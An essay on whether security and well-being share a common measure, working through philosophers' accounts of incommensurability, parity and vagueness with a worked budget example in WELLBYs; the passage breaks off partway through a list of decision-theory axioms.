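# Incommensurable values in public decisions: can a model set the exchange rate between security and well-being?

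## What does it mean to say that security and well-being have no common measure?

Two values are incommensurable when no common unit can measure them both. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that Aristotle doubted any single unit, including money, could measure goods that differ greatly in kind, though he thought an agreed currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. Governments face this problem whenever they draw up a budget, because one pot of money has to cover aims that seem to have little in common.

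Security and well-being are both aims of public decisions. Security here means the protection of people from attack, crime and disaster, and their freedom from fear of these dangers. Well-being means how well people's lives go, and researchers often measure it by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Some philosophers and policy scholars hold that values like these have no common measure, and that no economic, statistical or AI model can therefore determine how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. A model here is any explicit procedure, including a spreadsheet, that turns descriptions of options into a ranking or a choice.

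Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme S prevents an expected 40 deaths from attacks in a year. Programme W raises the life satisfaction of 20,000 people by half a point for a year. Economists call one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year a WELLBY, so W produces 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000 WELLBYs. S is better only if preventing one death is worth more than 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 WELLBYs, equivalent to one extra point for 250 people for a year, or five extra points for one person for fifty years.

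The figure of 250 is the break-even rate, which can be calculated from the descriptions of the two programmes by simple division, without any view about value. An exchange rate, by contrast, is the amount of one value that exactly makes up for the loss of one unit of the other. An official who puts the exchange rate at 300 WELLBYs per prevented death should fund S, and one who puts it at 200 should fund W. The dispute is over whether any calculation could show that one of them is mistaken. Some governments have adopted official values for both lives and WELLBYs, but adopting a rate does not show that it is correct.

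The calculation also adds up small gains to 20,000 people and compares the total with the lives of 40 others. Chang notes that John Rawls held that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another's hardship. That objection would apply even if security and well-being had a common unit, so it is best to separate it from the question of measurement.

### Conflict, measurement and comparison

Chang counts six meanings of "incommensurable" among writers on value, and people who argue about public spending tend to conflate three of them.

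Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford political theorist, applied the word "incommensurable" to values that nobody can realise in full at the same time. Chang illustrates this with knowledge and happiness, which conflict when someone learns that a spouse has been unfaithful, and with justice and mercy, which conflict when a judge sentences a criminal. S and W conflict too, but only because money is limited; the government could fund both with twice the budget. Martijn Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, distinguishes conflicts that arise from circumstances, as this one does, from conflicts that lie in the values themselves. Neither kind of conflict shows whether the values have a common measure. A person who may take ten pounds or twenty pounds, but not both, is choosing between options that exclude each other but are measured in the same unit.

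In the sense that matters most here, which Chang and Boot both use, two values are incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like a list of runners by finishing place. A cardinal scale also measures the gaps between them. Chang divides cardinal scales into interval scales, on which differences are meaningful but zero is not, and ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero. Fahrenheit is an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length in feet is a ratio scale, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

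The idea of having no common measure comes from Greek geometry. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) repeats, is the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is longer, but no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Chang adds that mathematicians later put both lengths on the single scale of the real numbers, so the case that gave the idea its name turned out not to be a true instance of it. This is a reason to doubt that incommensurability is easy to prove.

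Chang also separates the claim that no single unit measures every value from the stronger claim that no two values share a unit. The argument about S and W needs a claim of intermediate strength, that these two values share no unit. The lack of a universal unit does not establish this, because security and life satisfaction could share a unit even if fairness, friendship and beauty could not be measured.

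Incomparability, finally, is a relation between options, not between values in the abstract. Two options are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomparable options cannot share a cardinal scale, but options without a shared scale may still be comparable. If W were reduced to raising one person's life satisfaction by half a point for a year, nearly everybody would rank S above it without using any unit. The lack of a unit does not settle the further dispute over whether the original S and W are comparable, are "on a par" in a sense that Chang has proposed, or have an order that is merely vague.

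### The argument in steps

With those meanings apart, the case against a model that sets the rate looks like this:

1. Security and well-being are separate values. Neither reduces to the other, and they do not both reduce to some third value.
2. No cardinal unit measures both.
3. A model that ranks all options involving both values needs an exchange rate between them.
4. Facts alone do not fix that rate.
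5. So no model can fix it.
6. So a person or an institution has to judge.

We can call the whole chain of claims "no bridge", meaning that security and well-being have separate scales and there is no way to convert from one to the other. Someone can challenge each claim separately, and accepting one does not commit them to the next.

Jeremy Bentham would have stopped at step 1, since he held that every value is a quantity of pleasure. Chang reports that most philosophers find such views implausible, but adds that the matter depends on how to tell one value from another, and that philosophers have made little progress on this question.

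Two values can be distinct and still share a unit. An economist can price both safety and satisfaction at what people would pay for them without thinking they are the same thing. The economist only needs people to trade one against the other at rates that a researcher can observe.

Step 3, the need for an exchange rate, has an exception. Suppose officials hold that preventing even one death takes priority over any gain in life satisfaction, however large. Writers on value call this trumping. A model with that rule needs no exchange rate to rank S above W, or even above a version of W a thousand times bigger, though few people would accept the rule at that size. In a milder version, one value outweighs any amount of the other only once it reaches some threshold. So a model needs a rate only if enough of either value can outweigh the other. Most people probably think about deaths and life satisfaction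 this way, but it is an assumption about value that someone has to make.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A survey can measure the average rate at which people would trade a small risk of death against a better life, but it can't establish whether officials ought to use that rate. A critic may answer that a democratic government should give people what they want. That principle is reasonable, but it is a value judgment that the critic has added to the facts. Step 4 therefore holds, though it may matter less than its defenders hope. If nearly everyone accepted the critic's principle, the survey results would be enough to set the rate.

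The conclusion in step 5 is ambiguous. If it means that no model can derive the rate from facts alone, it repeats step 4. If it means that no model can work with a correct rate, it does not follow, because people can enter the rate as an input. In a passage that Boot quotes, the economist Amartya Sen likewise sees no difficulty in deciding what to do once "our priorities or weights over these values are clear enough". Boot replies that finding the right weights is the problem. He traces this problem to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw no scale for comparing how much two policies contribute to the common good when the goods differ in kind. One of Boot's own examples is a choice between a policy that gives more public security and one that better protects privacy. Sen's remark is true of a government that already has its weights, but it does not help a government that has to justify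 them to the people who lose by them.

Even step 6 needs a further premise, since a government that cannot calculate could toss a coin. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, denied that welfare has a single unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, he preferred a coin toss to a decision based on inadequate metaphysics.

### Berlin on ends and means

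The political form of the argument owes much to *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), a lecture Berlin gave at Oxford in 1958. Berlin begins with the idea that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical questions that "experts or machines" can settle. Politics starts when people disagree about ends. If S and W both aimed to prevent deaths, a machine could choose between them by counting the deaths each would prevent. Because they serve different ends, the choice is political on Berlin's account.

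Berlin's main concern was liberty, but his view extends easily to security and well-being. He listed happiness and security separately among the goals that the classical English political philosophers valued besides freedom. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Oxford Berlin archive's page about *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he again named security among the goods that can justify limits on freedom.

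Berlin wrote that when someone gives up freedom for the sake of others, a gain in justice, happiness or peace may compensate for it, "but the loss remains". He objected to describing the gain as another kind of freedom. A person can agree with him and still believe that 250 WELLBYs make up for one death, because someone can judge how much compensates for a loss without denying the loss. Berlin also thought that when principles conflict, one of them must yield, and not always for reasons that people can state clearly or generalise into rules. This is a stronger objection to a model, because a fixed exchange rate is such a rule.

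Berlin asserts that such values have no common measure more than he argues for it, and much of what he says about conflict between values does not address whether they can share a unit. People face "choices between ends equally ultimate", he wrote in a passage that also circulates under the title *Positive versus Negative Liberty*. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he called it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot live together. Both remarks concern values that nobody can have in full at once, which could be true even if the values shared a unit. The Mises Review finds a stronger reading in John Gray's book on Berlin, on which rival values cannot always be placed on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin describes his pluralism as ambiguous and in places obscure, so his work is better used as evidence that values conflict than as proof that no exchange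 rate exists.

### Neurath, Mises and planning without money

Economists had argued over units much earlier, in a dispute about socialism. Neurath ran a section on the war economy at the war ministry in Vienna during the First World War. He came away convinced that governments could plan in physical quantities in peacetime, as they had in wartime. He wrote in 1919 that states had fought the war "with ammunition and the supply of food, not with money" (from the English edition of Neurath's economic writings, quoted in Cockshott (2008), *Otto Neurath and calculation in kind*).

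Ludwig von Mises, also an Austrian economist, replied that a planner without money prices cannot calculate at all. A new railway line makes some goods cheaper to move but uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Unless the planner can express all of these in one unit, he cannot tell whether the line is worth building or which route it should take.

Mises thought that money could compare means of production but could not measure every value. An engineer calculating the profit from a hydroelectric plant cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except perhaps as lost tourism, and Mises thought the same was true of health, happiness and honour. He held that people judge such goods directly, and that knowing what they cost in money makes the judgement easier. He scorned attempts to put a monetary value on the lives lost in a war. Accordingly, Greenwood (2006) argues in *Commensurability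 and beyond* that Mises's case for money prices leaves room for values that money does not measure.

If that is right, the dispute between the two men has little bearing on S and W. Deaths prevented and lives improved are final goods, and Mises said, using wine and oil as his example, that a community can simply decide how much of one final good it prefers to how much of another. Money is used at an earlier step, to establish that the two programmes cost the same. Cockshott also quotes Neurath's reply that Mises himself condemned monopoly for destroying welfare, and so relied on a standard of welfare independent of money. The reply is fair, but a standard of welfare does not by itself provide a unit for measuring it.

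Neurath's later essay *Inventory of the Standard of Living* shows most clearly what he wanted in place of money. It describes how people live by means of a profile, or "silhouette", with a separate unit for each element. Suppose person A has three units of food, one of dwelling and three of health, while person B has two of food, three of dwelling and one of health. A is ahead in food and health, and B in dwelling. To say who lives better, one would need to know how much dwelling makes up for a unit of health, and Neurath offers no such rate. He wrote that science had so far failed to find a general unit, which leaves open that it might yet find one. He had been firmer in the early 1910s, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a cardinal measure of pleasure impossible even for one person, let alone across several. He wanted planners to lay out whole alternatives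 and judge directly which was the most desirable, with surveys and informed citizens to keep the process democratic.

Some of Neurath's examples concern something close to security. A firm's accounts record the labour that goes into a ton of iron, but nobody can tell from them whether a rise in output brought more accidents. Neurath wanted the number of accidents per ton recorded beside the hours of work.

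Neurath's hospital example already relies on an exchange rate, though he may not have noticed. One hospital with 500 tuberculosis patients cures 50 of them, but 10 of its 50 nurses catch the disease. Another cures only 45 out of 500, and no nurse falls ill. Neurath says that the first hospital has accomplished less. That is true if a cure and an infection count equally, since the first hospital then has a net gain of 40 cases and the second 45. But counting them equally is itself an exchange rate. The first hospital has five more cures and ten more infections, so anyone who thought one cure worth more than two infections would rank it higher. The comparison of S and W has the same form, with a break-even rate of 250 instead of 2. Neurath could be confident because both sides of his comparison are cases of the same disease and few people would put the rate above 2. Deaths and points of life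 satisfaction are different kinds of things, and there is no similar agreement about the rate between them.

### Is security separate from well-being?

Neurath is difficult to cite in support of separating security from well-being, because he treated protection from harm as part of well-being. He counted sickness, accidents and mortality among the conditions of life, along with food and housing, and he called one standard of living higher than another when it left people happier overall. Berlin, by contrast, listed security and happiness as different goals. The argument against a common measure assumes that they are different, so it depends heavily on which of the two is right. Chang's test for whether two values differ is whether there is anything more to having one than to having the other.

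Suppose security matters only as a means to well-being. Preventing deaths then matters because people go on to live satisfying lives, and calming fear matters because fear makes lives worse. On this view the exchange rate is mostly a matter of fact that an actuary could settle. If each person whom S saves can expect 40 more years at a life satisfaction of 7, a prevented death is worth 40 × 7 = 280 WELLBYs, and S is the better choice. If they can expect only 30 years, it is worth 210, and W is better.

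The multiplication nearly settles the question, but it treats a year at 0 on the scale as worth exactly as much as no life at all, and survey answers do not establish that. If life is instead worth no more than its absence at 2, the 40 years yield 40 × 5 = 200 WELLBYs, and W wins. In Chang's terms, a life-satisfaction scale is at best an interval scale until someone gives it a meaningful zero, and comparing longer lives with better lives requires that zero. Choosing it is a value judgement, but a far narrower one than the judgement the argument started with, and once a government has made it, the same zero can be used for every programme.

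Even if security is a separate value, fear affects well-being, so the break-even rate needs a correction. Suppose S also makes 100,000 people feel safer and raises the life satisfaction of each by 0.02 of a point for the year. S then produces 2,000 WELLBYs, and the break-even rate falls from 250 to (10,000 − 2,000) ÷ 40 = 200. Armed patrols that alarmed the public would raise the rate instead. An analyst who counts only S's effect on security will miss these changes.

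If security is a part of well-being, as health is, the argument against a common measure is weakened less. A whole can have parts with no unit in common, as Neurath's silhouettes do. The philosopher Michael Stocker, whom Chang cites, thinks that even one value can contain such differences, since a person can be torn between the rush of pleasure at good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. But S and W now serve a single end, so a researcher could hope to learn from people's overall satisfaction how much each part contributes to it. Satisfaction surveys would miss some effects, because people can lose protection without knowing it and those killed in an attack cannot respond.

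The case for treating security as a value in its own right begins with losses that people don't notice. If a town's flood defences had failed without anyone's knowledge, and no flood had come yet, the residents would be as satisfied as ever, but many people would say they had already lost something. Someone who regards security as a means will answer that the residents have lost only the prospect of good years later, and that expected WELLBYs capture this loss in full. That is a good answer for floods, but it is less convincing for attacks. Many people believe that a state owes its citizens protection from killers whatever the effect on average satisfaction, and such an obligation is hard to express as a quantity of well-being.

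## Can two options be compared without a common measure?

People rank many things without using a unit. Chang observes, in her *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incommensurability, that one option can be morally better than another without being better by some number of units. The political theorist Steven Lukes disagrees. He holds that anyone who calls one thing better than another must have some answer, however imprecise, to the question "how much better?". Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, replies that the question may instead be "in what way better?", which need not be answered with a number. Most comparisons aren't a matter of counting, though she grants that some are. If all that matters is the number of lives saved, then saving four is twice as good as saving two.

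Chang's main argument uses extreme cases. Many philosophers say that some things differ too much in kind to be compared, and they often cite the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang invents a third artist, Talentlessi, a very bad painter who shows the same kinds of creativity as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, but shows them badly. If the difference between music and the visual arts made Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo, it would also make him incomparable with Talentlessi. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so a difference in kind can't be enough to rule out comparison.

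The same holds for security and well-being. S is clearly better than a version of W that helps only one person. Likewise, if S only lowered one person's risk of death by one in a million, nearly everybody would prefer to raise the life satisfaction of 20,000 people by half a point. People don't need an exchange rate to see that a great gain in either value outweighs a trivial gain in the other.

### One more death prevented

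The original S and W are harder. Suppose an official has studied both programmes and can't say that either is better. She might conclude that they are equally good. To test this, let S+ be a version of S that costs the same but prevents 41 deaths. The argument then runs as follows:

1. S is not better than W, and W is not better than S.
2. S+ is better than S, because it prevents one more death and is otherwise the same.
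3. S+ is not better than W.
4. If S and W were equally good, anything better than S would also be better than W.
5. So S and W are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the 1950s and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The best-known version about value comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

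No model with a single exchange rate is consistent with both step 1 and step 3. Step 1 requires a rate of exactly 250 WELLBYs per prevented death, since any other rate makes S or W better. Step 3 requires a rate no higher than 10,000 ÷ 41, or about 244. If the official is right about both steps, every such model misdescribes her choice.

Steps 2 and 4 are hard to deny. But steps 1 and 3 rest on how things seem to the official, who might not see that S+ is better than W even if it is.

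### A rate that nobody knows

That gap leaves room for the view of philosophers whom Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls epistemicists. They hold that one option must be better or the two must be equal, even if nobody can tell which. Donald Regan is her example. On this view a correct rate exists. It might be 262, in which case S was better all along and the official did not know it. The extra death prevented improves S by only 2.5 per cent, and someone who can't place the rate to within 100 WELLBYs probably couldn't tell whether so small a change affects which option is better.

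This is the simplest reading of the argument, because it treats "better" like "longer". Given any two sticks, either one is longer or they are the same length, whether or not anyone has a ruler. Boot discusses a related view that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended about hard legal cases. Dworkin pointed out that failing to find a decisive argument on either side doesn't show that there is no right answer, so anyone who says there is none has to argue for it.

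Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, doubt that ignorance explains why some options are hard to compare. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between caring for his mother and leaving France to fight. They think more study or expert advice would not tell him whether duty to a country outweighs duty to a parent. Boot adds that complexity can't be the explanation either, since the difficulty remains in invented cases with only two variables. S and W form such a case, and the official already knows every number in it.

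An epistemicist can answer that she lacks knowledge of value, which nobody should expect to get from facts about the programmes. This answer is consistent, but the epistemicist must still explain what would make 262 the correct rate and 261 a mistake. Such an explanation is easy to give for lengths but hard to think of for deaths and life satisfaction, unless security matters only as a means to well-being.

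Of all the readings, this one supports a single-rate model best, because the rate is then an estimate of something real. A modeller could treat the correct rate as an uncertain quantity. If every rate from 150 to 400 were equally likely, the average would be 275, and S would have an expected worth of 40 × 275 = 11,000 WELLBYs, against 10,000 for W. But believing that a correct rate exists gives the modeller no evidence about its size, so the limits of 150 and 400 would need separate evidence.

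### Incomparability and the price of a friend

Raz accepts the official's judgements. He concludes that if neither programme is better and they are not equal, they are incomparable and reason does not settle the choice. This explains why preventing one more death does not make S better than W, since the two were not equal before. It fits less well with the extreme cases, because it seems strange that S could be incomparable with W and yet become better once it prevents enough deaths.

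Raz also argues that some goods are incomparable by their nature. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) sets out and criticises his argument. Suppose a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks these responses are part of what friendship is, so a person who lacks them cannot be a friend. He argues that the refusal must rest on a belief that friendship and money are incomparable. On his view, the person can't believe the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. Nor can she believe it is worth more, because then she should be glad to buy a friendship at that price, and she isn't.

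Chang replies that a friend can judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar. She adds that people may reach their view about comparability through philosophical reflection, and it would be odd if holding that view meant they had never had any friends. She thinks Raz has mistaken incomparability for what she calls emphatic comparability, the relation between a higher good and a lower one. Her reply seems right about the dollar. Raz could still ask why people who rank friendship above money don't try to buy friendship, but a relationship someone sells for cash probably isn't a friendship.

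Even if Raz were right about friends, his argument would not extend easily to public budgets. He accepts that people who would never sell a friendship will move to a distant city for better pay and let friendships lapse. Many who would refuse cash to let someone die would still limit what they spend to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. The refusal has its special meaning only when the exchange is direct. A government that funds W and not S is, like the rescuers, dividing a limited sum between good aims rather than taking money to let 40 people die.

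Raz also makes incomparability relative to the person. According to Raz, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends is not mistaken, but he is incapable of having friends. A similar result about security and well-being would be of little use to a government, because it has to act both for citizens who compare the two and for citizens who refuse to.

If S and W are incomparable, a model's rate does not estimate anything, and its ranking of the two comes entirely from a number someone put in. Chang and Raz disagree about whether an official could still justify a choice. Chang thinks nobody can justify choosing one of two incomparable options over the other. Raz thinks either choice is rationally acceptable, because the reasons for the rejected option do not defeat the reasons for the chosen one.

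### Parity

Chang extends the argument from extreme cases to try to keep Raz's premises while avoiding his conclusion. She imagines a long row of painters, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each only slightly more creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. Chang argues that a slight improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is also comparable with the next painter, and the next, and finally with Michelangelo.

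The same construction works for W. We start with a version that helps one person, which is clearly worse than S, and add one person at a time until it helps 20,000. If no single addition can make comparison impossible, S is comparable with the full W. But by the small-improvement argument, neither is better and they are not equal. If both arguments are sound, there must be a fourth way for two options to compare, which Chang calls parity.

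Some critics reply that "incomparable" means "neither better, nor worse, nor equal", which would rule out parity by definition. Chang answers with an imaginary philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good options incomparable. He has overlooked a possibility, and she thinks that anyone who recognises only three relations may have done the same. This is a good defence against the charge that parity makes no sense, but it does not show that any two options are on a par.

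The row of painters is the weaker part of Chang's case. It resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, though removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether Chang's argument has the same fault. Chang concedes that her arguments look suspiciously like sorites arguments, and she devotes the last stage of her case to showing that they are not. But a chain of harmless-looking steps is what one would expect if the boundary of "comparable" were blurred.

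Parity would also change what an exchange rate is for. In her chapter of the Andersson and Herlitz volume, Chang says that a person whose options are on a par can commit herself to one of them and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between banking and interior design can commit herself to the money, or to the independence, and then has more reason to take that path. A government might likewise commit itself to protecting people from attack, and a high rate in its model would then record this commitment rather than a discovery about value. But Chang is writing about people who shape their own lives. A ministry that commits itself to security also decides for those who would have gained from W, and they have made no such commitment.

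### Is "better" merely vague?

John Broome, another contributor to the Andersson and Herlitz volume, thinks that there are only the three usual relations and that hard cases arise because "better" is vague. He compares a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the purple definitely isn't, but for some colours in between, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are redder. Broome thinks the same is true of options. If W stays fixed while S prevents more and more deaths, S is definitely worse at first and definitely better in the end, but in between it is indefinite whether S is better.

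His account of vagueness uses sharpenings, which are the precise meanings that a vague word could have. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. For S and W, each sharpening of "better" can stand for one exchange rate. Steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are then not definitely true. S+ is better than W on some sharpenings and worse on others. In such cases the official has no fact to discover, but she is also wrong to say that S+ is definitely not better.

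Broome once supported this view with a general rule called the collapsing principle. It says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now admits that Luke Elson has refuted the rule. In Elson's counterexample, he prefers large countries for his holidays and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The rule implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large, and it isn't.

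That leaves Broome with two considerations. One is that comparisons seem to come in degrees. The case for S over W is stronger if S prevents 45 deaths than if it prevents 35, even if we can't say which option is better in either case. Vagueness explains this, because S is better than W on more of the sharpenings when it prevents 45 deaths. If S were definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to W in both cases, the case for S would seem to be equally strong in both.

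The other is a puzzle about choosing twice. Suppose ministers can fund S+ or W, and choose W. Before they spend any money, S+ becomes unavailable, and they can choose again between W and the original S. They switch to S. Each choice looks acceptable, yet they end up preventing 40 deaths when they could have prevented 41. Broome tells the story of Sartre's student, who turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain and accepts a more dangerous one the next day. If the options are definitely neither better nor worse than each other, it is hard to say what anyone did wrong. It is easy with sharpenings, because the ministers' first choice was a mistake on every rate above 244, and their second was a mistake on every rate below 250. Every rate is above 244, below 250, or both, so they definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer to which choice it was.

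In the same volume, Chang denies that anyone in such a story must have made a mistake. She thinks hard cases are the points at which people are free to change direction, even if they lose something by doing so. Someone may choose interior design over banking, then change her mind and take a banking job without the bonus she could have had earlier. This is persuasive for careers but less so for ministers, because another person dies as a result of their change of direction.

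Chang has a more serious objection. If it is vague whether a man is bald, people can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to argue about. Now suppose a minister decrees that S counts as better than W if it prevents at least 38 deaths. Anyone who doubted that S was better would still doubt it. Chang concludes that people who face hard cases are not looking for a more precise use of "better". Defenders of vagueness could answer that value words remain open to argument in a way that "bald" does not. She responds that vagueness would then no longer explain the difficulty. The objection is strong, and Broome's chapter does not resolve it.

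On Broome's view, a model with a single exchange rate uses one sharpening. Its ranking of S and W is more precise than the facts about value allow, though not false, and a model with a different sharpening would be no less correct.

### A range of permissible rates

Wlodek Rabinowicz, a Swedish philosopher, starts from attitudes instead of words. According to Broome, he holds that one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it, and that in hard cases it is permissible to prefer either. In the resulting model, one option is better than another only if every ranking that a reasonable person may adopt places it higher.

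For S and W, each ranking can represent an exchange rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a reasonable judge may adopt any rate from 150 to 400 WELLBYs per prevented death. S is then better than W if its break-even rate is below 150, and worse if that rate is above 400.

| Deaths S prevents | Break-even rate | Share of the range that favours S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0% | W is better |
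| 30 | 333 | 27% | Neither is better |
| 40 | 250 | 60% | Neither is better |
| 41 | 244 | 62% | Neither is better |
| 60 | 167 | 93% | Neither is better |
| 80 | 125 | 100% | S is better |

Every step of the small-improvement argument comes out true. S+ ranks above S at every permissible rate, so S+ is better than S. W still ranks above S+ at rates between 150 and 244, so S+ is not better than W. Extreme cases also get the right answer without anyone having to choose a single rate.

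In later work with the philosopher Alan Hájek, Rabinowicz added degrees to the model, so that an option comes closer to being better as more permissible rankings favour it. The third column of the table roughly shows these degrees, if every rate in the range counts equally. At 60 deaths, S is almost better than W. This partly addresses Broome's point that comparisons come in degrees.

Rabinowicz uses the same arithmetic as Broome, but where Broome finds it indefinite at 40 deaths whether S is better, Rabinowicz concludes that it is definitely not better and that an official may prefer either programme. He can also say what was wrong with the ministers' two choices. To prefer W to S+ they needed a rate below 244, and to prefer S to W they needed one above 250, so no permissible ranking fits both. Broome doubts that this is enough, because the ministers may have changed their minds between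 the choices, as people are usually free to do. He thinks that appealing to money pumps (series of trades that leave people with inconsistent preferences worse off) merely describes the bad outcome again.

A modeller needs to know whether a range like this contains several permissible rates or reflects uncertainty about one correct rate. An epistemicist who thinks the correct rate is between 150 and 400 has good reason to average, and at 40 deaths the average favours S. But if every rate in the range is permissible, the average is only one of them, and an official who prefers 200 makes no error. Reporting only the average therefore assumes the epistemicist view without stating it.

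The limits of the range also need a defence, and clear cases provide part of it. If each prevented death counts the same, anyone who is certain that S is better at 80 deaths must put the rate above 125, and anyone who is certain that W is better at 20 must put it below 500. Narrowing the range further takes more judgement. With exact limits of 150 and 400, S is not better than W at 66 deaths but is better at 67. Few people would believe that one death makes so much difference, and it is more plausible that the limits are themselves vague. Rabinowicz's model therefore still requires a government to judge how much security is worth, but less exactly, which may make agreement easier.

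### How much can S improve without winning?

Boot thinks the usual discussion, with its small improvements, makes the problem look milder than it is. He accepts that options can be comparable when their values have no common unit. This can happen when one value is definitely more important, as basic liberties are more important than extra wealth for people who already have enough. It can also happen when the difference in one value is trivial. For example, a society with much more liberty than its neighbour and only slightly less equality is better, other things being equal. But when neither value is clearly more important and both differences are large, Boot calls the options incompletely comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not even roughly equal.

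His main example comes from medicine. A budget can pay to treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients are severely ill and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. The other half are less ill and would each gain two. Policy A treats the severely ill and yields 500 QALYs. Policy B treats the others and yields 1,000. Suppose neither policy seems better, and then B's yield doubles to 2,000 QALYs. Boot finds it plausible that B is still not better than A. But if the original policies had been even roughly equal, doubling B's yield would surely have made B better, so they were not roughly equal. Boot concludes that no number of QALYs even roughly balances the priority given to the sickest patients, although he allows that B might become better than A if its benefit were vast enough.

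A permissible range has the same effect. With rates from 150 to 400, S can go from preventing 30 deaths to preventing 60 without becoming better than W. Boot directs the argument against philosophers who describe such cases as a loose kind of equality. He cites Derek Parfit, who thought that a person might reasonably save either his own life or the lives of strangers, whether there were two or two thousand, and who called such comparisons very imprecise. Boot replies that no kind of equality could still hold after a thousandfold improvement. He makes the same objection to parity, which he takes Chang to regard as imprecise equality. He allows, however, that his conclusions about weights do not depend on the relation's name.

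Not everyone will share his judgement about the patients. Someone who thinks that 2,000 QALYs for the less ill clearly outweigh 500 for the severely ill has accepted an upper limit on how much severity counts, so doubling the benefit settles the choice. The argument therefore depends on how wide the zone of hard cases is.

Boot cites as evidence a study by Erik Nord, who asked medical professionals and other well-informed people how much total health benefit they would give up to favour the sickest. The weights implied by their answers differed by a factor of up to 70. Boot grants that disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, and some of the spread may come from people who found the questions confusing. But if the range for S and W were that wide, S might prevent 700 deaths instead of 10 and still not be better than W. The permissible-range model would still be correct,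 but it would settle very few real budget decisions.

Boot concludes that reason alone cannot give these values determinate weights. The weights a person favours depend heavily on upbringing and culture, and another reasonable person will favour different ones. He accepts that there is some justification for choosing an option that is no worse than its rival, and that this may be enough when choosing a career, but he denies that it is enough in public life. A judge with two valid claims before her may not simply pick one, as a shopper picks one of two cheeses, because the choice matters a great deal to the parties. An official who values a prevented death at 300 WELLBYs in her model is in a similar position. She can show the people who would have gained from W that S was no worse, but she cannot give them a reason for using 300 when 200 was also permissible.

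## Does consistent choice already imply an exchange rate?

An official who can't justify a rate of 300 WELLBYs per prevented death over a rate of 200 still has to fund one programme. Critics of incommensurability argue that her choice reveals a rate anyway. If she funds W, she gives up 40 prevented deaths for 10,000 WELLBYs, so she has treated a prevented death as worth at most 250 WELLBYs. If she funds S, she has treated it as worth at least 250. On this view, every government already has exchange rates, and the only question is whether it states them and applies them consistently.

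A reader commenting on McCay's essay about incommensurability, *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, went further, arguing that nearly every action carries some chance of trading one value against another, so anyone who took the values to be incommensurable would be permanently paralysed. But few defenders of incommensurability predict paralysis, as the legal scholar Richard Craswell observes in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*. They accept that people choose but deny that any scale justifies the choice.

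The same reader also argued that the official should act as though the two values were commensurable, because nobody can be certain that they aren't. If they are incommensurable, she has no reason to favour either programme, and if they aren't, she may have one. This is a fair argument for thinking about the exchange rate, but it doesn't establish what the rate is.

The objection is stronger when it compares several choices. Suppose the government that funded W had earlier built a flood barrier, giving up 400 WELLBYs for each death the barrier prevented. The barrier implies a rate of at least 400 and W a rate of at most 250, so no single rate fits both. If ministers can scale the programmes up and down, a smaller barrier that prevented 5 fewer deaths would have kept 2,000 WELLBYs. Moving money from W to S would have prevented 8 more deaths and given up the same 2,000. Together, these changes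 would have prevented three more deaths with no loss of life satisfaction, which even someone who thinks deaths and WELLBYs have no common measure should want.

### What the representation theorems prove

Economists often support the objection with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who chooses among gambles as well as certain outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives four axioms that lead to the result:

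- **Completeness:** of any two options, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if she prefers X to Y, she prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent is the same in both gambles, and likewise for other chances.
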